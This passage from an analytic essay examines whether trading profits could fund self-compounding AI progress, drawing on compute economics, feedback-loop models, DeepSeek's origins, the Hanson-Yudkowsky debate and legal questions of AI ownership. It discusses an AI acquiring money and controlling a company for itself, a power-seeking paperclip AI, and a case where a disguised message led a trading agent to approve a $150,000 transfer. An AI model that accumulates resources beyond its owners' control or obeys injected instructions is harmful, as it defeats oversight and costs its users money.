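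This reduces the number and size of the final training runs that the budgets in the earlier table can buy. Ten billion dollars would rent the compute for 47 runs of 10²⁶ operations, but a laboratory that split its compute as OpenAI did would get fewer than five finished runs of that size, along with the experiments needed to make them worthwhile. With $100 million, it could afford a final run of about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). That figure excludes most of the research Anthropic needed to learn how to train it, so a fund that budgeted $30 million for a similar model would need far more money unless it could copy the methods.

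### Big spenders and good models

Spending more on compute does not reliably produce the best model. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has some of the world's largest data centres and borrowed $40 billion, partly for more GPUs. Yet on 10 November 2026, Elon Musk said xAI's Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, International Business Times UK reported. The admission is believable because Musk had strong commercial reasons to say the opposite. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, and that time has not yet passed.

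Some earlier spending on compute also produced disappointing models. As of May 2025, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 had the largest known pretraining runs, but according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), they didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute. Redwood Research suspects that OpenAI did not apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores 12 points lower. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies able to spend billions of dollars on a frontier model, and judged in spring 2026 that three of them were spending without success.

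Chang and Hsiao reported in *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race* (January 2026) that Anthropic claimed to lead with much less compute and capital than its competitors. Its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed efficient algorithms and good data over scale. Anthropic's purchases were still large enough to raise chip rents for everyone else.

These cases show that compute alone is not enough, but they are weak evidence that it matters little. The comparison includes only companies that have spent enormous sums and leaves out the thousands that could not afford to. A company's total compute also differs from the amount used to develop a particular model, because data centres serve customers as well as researchers, and chips delivered in October cannot have helped a model that finished training in August. Success also attracts money, so a laboratory with a good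 model and a big budget may have had the model first.

Better methods can also hide the effect of compute. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a rival can cancel out a twofold advantage in chips with methods that are five months newer, and a tenfold advantage with methods about 15 months newer. SpaceX could therefore be behind even if its chips improve its models as much as the scaling law predicts.

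AI costs less to develop for companies that follow the leaders. Chinese developers can reuse techniques that American laboratories have already proved, and train their own models on the outputs of American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. The success of cheaper models could therefore also mislead a fund into thinking that it could get almost to the frontier on its own with far fewer chips than the leaders have.

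Patel sees the small gap as evidence that data drives progress, because a competitor can extract data from a public model but not the tricks used to train it. Whatever the reason for the gap, a newcomer made rich by trading profits can probably use its money to get within a few months of the leaders, as long as there are leaders to follow. Overtaking them requires original research.

### When one input limits the other

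Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much of it a laboratory gets from its inputs. Let *K* be the compute available for experiments and *L* the amount of skilled work, by people or by AI. A standard form is

*R* = [*γK*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *γ* is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose the weights are equal and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input. The table shows how many times as much research it gets if it adds skilled work while its compute stays the same.

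| Elasticity | 10 times the work | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to *R* = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*). This is like a job with two steps that each take half the time, such as designing an experiment and running it. A thousand extra designers can make the design step almost instant, but the experiment takes as long as before, so the laboratory can at most double its output. With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes *R* = (½√*K* + ½√*L*)², and *R* can grow without limit as skilled work increases, whatever happens to compute.

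The table also applies if the inputs are swapped. A trading fund that buys 100 times as much compute but can't find any more good researchers gets 1.98 times as much research if the elasticity is 0.5, and 30 times as much if it is 2. A low elasticity therefore makes money less useful when one of the inputs can't be bought.

An elasticity below one always produces an upper limit, but the limit may be very high. With equal weights, the limit is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), which gives 16 for an elasticity of 0.8 and 512 for 0.9. Showing that the elasticity is below one is therefore not enough to show that the limit matters in practice.

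If the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, the result depends on the weight given to each input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this case for technological research in general and gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7, because staff account for about 70 percent of research spending in the United States. A hundred times as much cognitive work then produces 25 times as much research effort. But AI research relies much more heavily on machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were only about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one-third, a hundred times as much cognitive work produces less than five times as much research effort.

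### Two estimates from the same data

People who expect researchers to substitute easily for compute argue that good researchers need fewer experiments, because they can choose the most promising ideas, design tests carefully and run them on small models. Others reply that some ideas work on a small model but fail on a large one, so somebody eventually has to pay for a large test. Tom Davidson summarised this dispute in a 2025 post on whether compute bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion. Later that year, two economists tried to settle it with data.

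Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that if compute can easily replace researchers, laboratories should shift strongly towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated that each 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to salaries raises compute per researcher by 2.58 percent, which means substitution is very easy.

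They then repeated the calculation, measuring compute by the number of experiments a laboratory could run on models close in size to its largest, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

A simplified case shows how both results can come from the same laboratory. Suppose salaries double and the price of an operation falls by nine-tenths, so that compute becomes 20 times cheaper relative to researchers. The laboratory responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. But its largest model has also become 100 times as big. A full-size experiment now costs five times as much relative to a salary, and the laboratory still runs one per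 researcher, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

The disagreement is about whether researchers need experiments that grow along with the largest models. If they can learn what they need from small experiments, the first measure is appropriate. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two, and neither number deserves much confidence. Taken literally, an elasticity of 2.58 with equal weights implies that a laboratory with no computers would still do about a third as much AI research.

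A more serious problem with the estimate near zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This is close to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. By contrast, Epoch AI's figure for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The sources may differ partly because they count different things as research. The estimate also relies on only 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

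A single elasticity may be the wrong thing to look for. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another. As AI improves, the share of tasks only people can do shrinks, so a shortage of researchers matters less over time, even though each remaining human task is still essential.

While there are many tasks that AI does not speed up, they greatly limit overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast at a leading laboratory but speeds up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Similarly, if engineering takes 40 percent of the time and nothing else changes, making it 1.6 times as fast makes the whole process 1/(0.6 + 0.4/1.6) = 1.18 times as fast.

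METR's study of Anthropic is more recent and found a much larger effect. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. For now, the best evidence on this question is not public. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare how much each achieves. This would be expensive, but it would be more informative than another 27 observations of company budgets.

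### The rising cost of new ideas

Even a laboratory that can buy every input in the right proportions still faces the problem that the easiest discoveries usually come first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures this by comparing the growth of several industries with the number of researchers behind it. The density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady pace for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

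AI research also seems to need growing effort to keep up its pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and experimental compute, have each grown about threefold a year. These figures mostly predate the widespread use of AI agents in research, and a higher estimate of efficiency growth, such as the sixfold one, would suggest better returns to research effort.

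One way to get those figures is to assume that the rate of discovery is proportional to effort. A laboratory that triples its effort every year would then become 27 times as efficient in three years. A fund that started with the same methods and budget, but kept the budget constant, would become only about 4.3 times as efficient. It would discover as much in the third year as in the first, but each year's discoveries would be a smaller proportion of what it already had.

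A trading strategy at its capacity produces this kind of constant budget. Medallion's profits of about $7 billion a year would pay for a large laboratory, but they did not triple from one year to the next. The fund could make up some of the difference by copying its rivals' published methods and hiring their former staff, but its progress would then depend on how much of their research became available.

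## Whether the gains compound

A constant budget produces steady progress, but the budget has to grow for trading profits to lead to something dangerous. Money buys chips and skilled work, which produce better AI, which earns more money for the next round. This loop can speed up, grow steadily or run down, depending on how much of each gain remains after one cycle.

### A model of the loop

The elasticity of profit to spending is the percentage by which profit rises when spending rises by 1 percent. It is different from the elasticity of substitution used earlier. The elasticity of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. Suppose 1 percent more money buys 1 percent more inputs, 1 percent more inputs make the AI 0.25 percent better, and an AI that is 1 percent better earns 2 percent more. The loop's elasticity is then 1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so 1 percent more money in one round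 brings only 0.5 percent more in the next.

If *M* is the money in one round and *p* is this product, the money in the next round is

*M*(next) = *k*·*M*ᵖ.

Here *k* stands for everything else that affects earnings, such as chip prices, published methods and the size of the market. The model assumes that the owner spends all the money every round and that nothing bought in one round is still useful in the next. The last two columns of the table use the same *p* and *k* but start with different sums.

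| Round | *p* = 0.5, *k* = 1,000 | *p* = 1.5, *k* = 0.01 | *p* = 1.5, *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $28,000 | $3,500 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $48,000 | $2,100 |
| 3 | $316,000 | $104,000 | $960 |
| 4 | $562,000 | $334,000 | $300 |
| 5 | $750,000 | $1.9 million | $52 |
| 6 | $866,000 | $27 million | $4 |

With *p* at 0.5, the money grows 100-fold in the first round, tenfold in the second and about threefold in the third. It levels off at $1 million, because 1,000 × √1,000,000 is 1,000,000, so fast early growth is poor evidence that the growth will last. An owner who started with $50 million would have only $7 million after one round and would also end up at $1 million.

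If *p* is exactly 1, the money is multiplied by *k* every round, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If *p* is above 1, growth gets faster, but only for an owner who starts above a threshold, which is $10,000 in the example. Someone who starts with $5,000 loses almost everything.

### The weakest step for a trader

In the earlier derivation of price impact, a trader's maximum profit grows with the cube of the edge, so the last step has an elasticity of 3. A small buyer who spends 1 percent more on compute also gets about 1 percent more of it. For *p* to exceed 1, 1 percent more spending on AI therefore only has to raise the edge by more than a third of 1 percent. Ten times the spending would have to multiply the edge by more than 2.15. For example, a trader who was right about a share's direction 53 percent of the time would have to be right about 57 percent of the time after spending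 ten times as much.

Little evidence suggests that spending on AI does this. In the live trading test described earlier, models with higher general scores earned no more than the others. Medallion's managers could pay for any research they thought worthwhile, yet they kept the fund near $10 billion for years, which closely resembles the levelling off in the table. The trading edge is also limited because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, and rivals' research keeps reducing it.

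The step from better AI to a larger edge is therefore the most likely to keep *p* low. Buying compute could also become a problem for a very large fund, because its orders would push up rental prices.

### Outside progress and rivals

The owner may also benefit from progress made by others. Chips get cheaper, laboratories publish methods and markets grow, all of which raise *k*. With *p* at 0.5, doubling *k* raises the final level from $1 million to $4 million. If *k* doubles every round, the money eventually grows about fourfold every round, even though it would level off without others' progress. Rapid growth in a company's budget therefore doesn't show that its loop is self-sustaining.

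Outside progress also helps competitors. If two funds have the same *k* and *p*, *k* cancels out of the ratio of their money, and each round raises that ratio to the power *p*. Suppose one fund has 100 times as much money as the other. If *p* is 0.5, it has ten times as much after one round and about three times as much after two. If *p* is 1, it still has 100 times as much. The lead grows only if *p* is above 1. If *p* is 1.5, for example, the richer fund has 1,000 times as much money after one round.

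When *p* is below 1, a lasting lead has to come from a better *k*, such as a secret method or unusually good staff. A fund whose *k* is twice its rival's ends up with four times as much money, whichever started richer. So a trading windfall is worth much less in the long run than knowledge that rivals lack.

The same applies to growth rates. A fund that doubled its research budget every year would be doing very well, but a laboratory that started with the same budget and tripled it every year would be spending more than seven times as much after five years.

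### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, is the best example of trading profits turning into an AI laboratory. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at university and tried several other fields before he succeeded in finance. He described the fund's GPU purchases to the journalist 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. The fund had about 100 GPUs in 2015, the year it was founded, and about 1,000 in 2019. That year it built a cluster called Firefly I for around 200 million yuan ($30 million). In 2021 the money it managed reached 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), and it invested 1 billion yuan ($155 million) in Firefly II, a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. It announced its move into large language models in April 2023 and named the new company DeepSeek in May.

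Liang said "just a few cards" would have been enough for the fund's trading, and that he bought the rest of its hardware mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) dates his purchases of thousands of Nvidia chips to 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China. A Chinese fund that had waited to see whether language models would succeed could not have bought the same chips legally.

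High-Flyer passed on skill as well as money, because the staff it lent DeepSeek already knew how to run a large cluster cheaply. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the engineers built Firefly II from a cheaper version of the A100 and wrote their own software to make up for its slower connections. The cluster achieved about 83 percent of the performance of Nvidia's standard servers at about half the total cost, partly because it needed only 122 network switches instead of 1,320. On those figures, each yuan bought roughly 1.6 times as much computing, which corresponds to a higher *k* in the model.

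The skills DeepSeek took from High-Flyer were machine learning and computer engineering, which the fund had also used for trading. Many of High-Flyer's original employees had worked on AI before they worked in finance, and DeepSeek recruited mostly recent graduates. Nothing suggests that a talent for predicting share prices made anyone better at designing language models.

High-Flyer's loop also has a gap, because there is no public evidence that DeepSeek's models helped its trading business. Liang said in 2023 that the language models had no direct connection with that business. The Edge Singapore reports that after the fund's peak, it apologised to investors and stopped accepting new money, and its assets fell to about 60 billion yuan. It later recovered, with an average return of 56.6 percent in 2025. FX Leaders' *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025* credits a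 change of strategy, under which the fund only bets on rising prices, and estimates that its fees could exceed $700 million.

For a time, the profits were enough to fund DeepSeek. Liang told Yu in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, only the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek may have had more chips than it disclosed, though the evidence is thin. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said it had 50,000 H100s, but ThePrint reports that he gave no evidence.

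In June 2026 DeepSeek accepted outside money for the first time. It raised more than $7.4 billion, about $3 billion of it from Liang himself, to pay for research and computing, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. At the 2025 level, the fund's fees would take more than ten years to match the $7.4 billion. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that DeepSeek's American rivals had raised far more, with $122 billion for OpenAI in March and $65 billion for Anthropic in May.

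A trading fund paid for DeepSeek, which became one of the best laboratories in China but could not keep up with the leaders' spending. Lack of money may not be the main reason. An analyst quoted by Outlook Business argues that DeepSeek has no use for an American-sized budget while it cannot buy American chips.

### D. E. Shaw and Renaissance

David Shaw taught computer science at Columbia University before he founded the hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 1988. By his fiftieth birthday, in 2001, he felt he was "getting stupider with every passing year" as a scientist. Institutional Investor's *David Shaw’s War On Cancer* describes how he then assembled 75 scientists and engineers over seven years in a company called D. E. Shaw Research and spent tens of millions of dollars on Anton, a supercomputer that simulates how proteins and other molecules move. Shaw was Anton's chief architect. He had first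 encountered the problem in the 1980s, while designing a supercomputer for AI.

Shaw's trading fortune bought hardware that was better for its purpose than anything on the market. The Next Platform reports that one chip from the third Anton, delivered in 2020, ran the company's simulation software about 20 times as fast as an A100. Fewer than 40 people designed, built and programmed it. However, the three generations of chips took 13 years, starting in 2007, and the company did not sell the machines. Shaw paid for each generation out of his own fortune, and the machines added nothing to it. The Next Platform argues that selling them could have paid for their successors.

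Renaissance earned far more than High-Flyer, and its staff had an even better background in AI. Peter Brown, its chief executive, was the first graduate student of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He then worked at IBM on models that predicted the next word of a text, as ChatGPT does, but learned from only about 100 million words. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), he says he left for Renaissance in 1993 "purely for financial reasons", after his daughter was born and Renaissance offered to double his pay. Money drew AI skill into trading in this case, whereas the argument depends on trading profits going into AI.

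Renaissance has built no AI laboratory comparable to DeepSeek. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, gave much of his fortune to research in mathematics, science and autism. *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) mentions a $500 million gift in 2023 to the endowment of Stony Brook University, where Simons had led the mathematics department. That is about three times what High-Flyer invested in Firefly II.

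The three firms differed because their founders wanted different things. Each founder put trading money into the subject he had cared about before he was rich: Liang into AI, Shaw into supercomputers and Simons into mathematics. Money and technical skill don't explain the difference, because all three firms had plenty of both. Timing also mattered, since Simons and Shaw made their fortunes long before anyone could buy enough chips to train a good language model.

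Three famous funds are a small and biased sample, and most rich traders have never founded a laboratory. But the pattern fits the earlier point that somebody has to decide how to spend the money, since a narrow trading system has no interests of its own to return to. There is also no public evidence that either laboratory's discoveries raised its founder's trading profits, so none of the three cases shows that the gains compound.

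### Selling AI instead of trading with it

AI companies do run a loop in which they sell the use of their models, spend the revenue on chips and research, and sell the better models that result. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing AI companies' revenue growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing faster.

This loop doesn't depend on other traders' mistakes, so it avoids the weak step from better AI to a larger edge. A model that can do more kinds of work also has more potential customers. The uncertainty is instead how much of a model's value its developer can keep. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth far more to their users than the companies earn from them. Competition pushes prices down further. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, DeepSeek charges about one-eleventh of GPT-5.5's price for input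 text to its V4 Pro model and one-thirty-fifth for output text.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories mostly spend investors' money rather than revenue, and investors are paying for profits they expect in later rounds. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Medallion would take more than 11 years to earn that much at its average rate from 2010 to 2018.

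Investors can keep a loop growing even when its own elasticity is below 1, for as long as they expect later profits. The size of these budgets therefore reflects investors' confidence and is only weak evidence of whether the gains compound. A trading fund is at a disadvantage because it has to earn its research budget before spending it, while its rivals can spend investors' money now on the prospect of profits in the 2030s.

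### How close AI is to accelerating itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, works out when such loops become self-sustaining. As in the simple model, the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If several loops run through the same system, their strengths add up, with some adjustments. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs. Unlike the simple model, theirs lets knowledge accumulate, so if the total is below 1, progress slows down but doesn't stop.

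The central loop contains no money. Better AI speeds up research, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. The paper multiplies three numbers:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold gain. This is the same relationship as the 15 points per tenfold increase given earlier.
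- The response of research to capability is how much research effort rises for each extra point on the index, as a fraction.

For the product to exceed 1, the last number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that switching to a new model that scores one point higher than the old one must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the effect was close to zero, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point. The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. An improvement of one point leads to a further 0.6 points, then 0.36, and so on. The boost is substantial, about two and a half points in all including the first, but it eventually runs out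 because each further gain is smaller than the last.

The 9 percent is probably too high for the period as a whole, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. But it is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which also suggests the effect is growing. A loop that averaged 0.6 could be closer to 1 by the end of the period.

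The calculation also leaves out the full model's money loops, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated these loops and expect them to be slower, but their formula shows roughly what would be needed. If the central loop supplies 0.6, the money loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. Counting only the compute used for training, each extra point would then have to raise a company's budget by about 6 percent.

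This looks achievable. If revenue triples in a year when models gain 10 to 15 points, roughly Claude's recent pace, each point corresponds to an 8 to 12 percent rise in revenue. This rate is probably the best argument that AI companies' gains could soon compound. But some of the growth came from customers still discovering what older models could do. The formula also assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price, which was not true in 2026. A company gains customers by being better than its competitors, so it gains less from a one-point improvement if every other model improves by a point too.

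Even a loop that exceeds 1 may not stay above 1. The paper gives the example of a system with two components, where AI can speed up the design of only one. Progress is rapid until that component is nearly perfect, and then the other one limits the whole system. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

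AI might also improve quickly only at narrow tasks. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check, so models could become extraordinarily good at making them while improving much more slowly at running a business or forecasting a market. AI research would then speed up without making the AI earn much more, and the loop of earning money and reinvesting it in capability would stay weak.

### Hanson's UberTool and Yudkowsky's reply

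*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008, opens with Robin Hanson's thought experiment about a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that improve one another: tool A helps to make a better B, B a better C, and C a better A. It sells at most a few minor patents and uses the improved tools only to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to start competing openly when its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

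He doubts that anything would. He writes that a set of tools sometimes happens to meet conditions that let it improve itself especially fast, but such bursts usually run out quickly, and at most three in human history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. His test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people had them. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

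Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few brilliant insights, and those improvements usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools. A company that keeps its tools to itself gives up that help. He adds that competitors stay closer together when information leaks between them, when they share standards and when they depend on one another for supplies. He thinks information has become much leakier over history, so he expects future gains to spread.

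Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors matter and added another, recursivity, which is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage, in which earlier wins make later ones easier, together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse makes it quicker to edit a document but does very little to improve the thinking needed to invent the next tool, so in the simple model Engelbart's *p* was close to zero. An AI that designs AI, by contrast, improves the designer. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

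The evidence since then supports Yudkowsky on recursivity. A loop of strength around 0.6 may fall short of 1, but it is far stronger than anything Engelbart had. Hanson looks right about leaks. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, and when DeepSeek cut its prices in 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent soon followed. Liang told Yu that keeping a model's design secret gives only a short-lived advantage.

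But most of these leaks happen because AI companies sell their models, which lets rivals study them and train on their outputs. UberTool would avoid that by selling nothing, but it would still have to pay for its research in the meantime. Trading would solve this problem unusually well, because a company could trade with its AI, never show it to a customer, and spend the profits on improving it. Renaissance similarly kept its methods secret for three decades. This may be the best reason for a would-be UberTool to trade, even though sales bring in more money.

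Staying secret would limit the company's budget. If it were as profitable as Medallion, it would have about $7 billion a year, while its competitors raise ten times that in a single share sale. It would also miss what they learn from millions of customers. To pull ahead, it would need to grow faster than they do, so its private improvements would have to be worth more than the money and information it gave up by staying hidden.

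### Whether an AI would build a stronger one

All of this assumes that whoever runs the loop wants it to continue, which may not be true of an AI acting for itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans argues that an AI would have the same reason as people to fear a more powerful AI. He uses Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and might seize all the world's resources to do it.

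In Gans's model, agents differ in strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. The paperclip AI starts with no strength. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. If the paperclip AI switches on such a specialist, the specialist becomes stronger than it and takes its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. Without the specialist, it can make at least some, so it doesn't switch one on.

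A cautious AI would still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they gain no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. The argument therefore allows most of the loop to continue. But Gans counts innovative ways of trading for resources as a way to gain power, so a cautious AI might decline to create a brilliant trader that it couldn't control.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of serving it. He argues that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it would keep gathering power and using up resources that could have become paperclips. This argument depends on AIs being no better than people at specifying goals for other AIs. He also accepts that his conclusion fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. It would then not have to trust a separate agent, and the paperclip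 disaster would again be possible.

Another problem is that Gans's AI has no competitors. People already face the problem he describes, since nobody knows how to guarantee control of a much more capable AI. Companies build more capable ones anyway, partly because they expect others to do so if they stop. An AI with rivals would be in a similar position, because refusing to create a powerful successor protects its resources only if nobody else creates one.

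## Who may hold the money and how others can respond

Even a fund whose gains compound depends on other people to recognise that it owns the money. Banks have to honour its withdrawals and courts have to enforce its contracts, and a government that objects can interfere with both. An AI acting for itself has a more basic problem because it can't legally own anything.

### Who owns what an AI earns

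The law treats an AI system as a tool of whoever uses it, so it cannot own shares, sign a contract or be sued. When it places a trade, the person or company that owns the account takes the profit or loss. Owners and developers also can't easily shift blame to the AI. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California rule, in force since January 2026, for lawsuits over harm an AI allegedly caused. A developer or user who is sued may not argue that the AI acted autonomously.

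An AI's hold on money with no traceable owner would be legally weak. Fagan (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that the law can assign abandoned property to a new owner when nobody can trace the old one. He expects AI systems that copy and govern themselves to complicate such rules. But if courts applied the rules as they stand, the money might go to a person or company with a claim to it, and the AI would have no standing to object.

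### Whether software can control a company

Companies can own property, so an AI might get most of the benefits of ownership by controlling one. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows this. He relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners (called members) can largely decide how it runs. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes a founder who writes an agreement binding the company to follow a program's decisions and then gives up membership. The company could still own property and make contracts, but nobody inside it could overrule the program.

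Another legal scholar, Matt Scherer, thinks courts would not let a company continue after its only member had left. As Bayern presents the criticism, a literal reading of the statutes might permit such a company, but judges would treat it as an abuse. Bayern replies that company law has absorbed odd ideas before. Some lawyers once saw single-owner companies as a loophole, and they are now common. He adds that one willing state would be enough, because other states generally accept the home state's rules on how a company governs itself.

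Both men are predicting what judges would do. Even if Bayern is right, the company would have to obey the same regulations as any other, and a state could go to court to dissolve it. Legislatures could also repeal the statutes. Bayern claims only that software could gain the basic legal abilities of a person, such as owning property and making contracts, and he leaves constitutional rights aside.

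LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading and finds it alarming. A program that controlled a company could do business and accumulate wealth under the company's identity without revealing that it was a program. He expects such companies to do best in crime, since a program can't be imprisoned. He also doubts that governments could regulate them, because companies can move to more lenient jurisdictions and officials often don't know who controls the companies they register.

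But secrecy would make large purchases difficult. Banks that finance data centres want a customer with a strong credit rating, and a company that hides who runs it is unlikely to have one. LoPucki's argument is more convincing for many small criminal businesses than for one company trying to lease 24,000 chips.

Reyes (2021) reported that several American states had changed their business law to accommodate firms run entirely by code. Other states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed or considered bans on legal personhood for AI, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). The sponsor of Oklahoma's proposed ban said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

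A ban on AI personhood might not affect Bayern's arrangement, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only makes the company's decisions. A 2025 Ohio bill would go further by stopping AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

### What brokers and exchanges allowed in 2026

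Brokers have avoided these questions by keeping every account in a customer's name. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to a separate trading account, which its *Agentic Trading overview* describes as an ordinary individual account. The agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in this one. The customer is responsible for every trade, including those the agent makes without asking.

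In September Robinhood offered simpler agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who can give an OpenAI or Anthropic model instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that over 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts and that there were nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be about 200 per account, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

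Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, opened its platform to agents in August. Staunstrup (2026) writes in *AI-agenter får börja handla på världens största kryptobörs* that a customer can give an agent its own sub-account. Binance sets no limit on what the agent may trade or lose beyond the amount the customer puts in. Kraken, Coinbase and OKX have similar features. According to Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs*, the agent can't take money from the customer's main account or send it to outside addresses. An agent that made large profits there could not spend them on chips unless the customer withdrew the money.

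Agents can also lose money to people who trick them. Staunstrup describes a case from May 2026 in which a user's disguised message got an agent linked to the chatbot Grok to approve a $150,000 cryptocurrency transfer. He also cites a study by several universities in which direct attacks of this kind on AI trading agents succeeded in more than 79 percent of tests. To keep a fortune, an AI would have to be much harder to fool than these agents.

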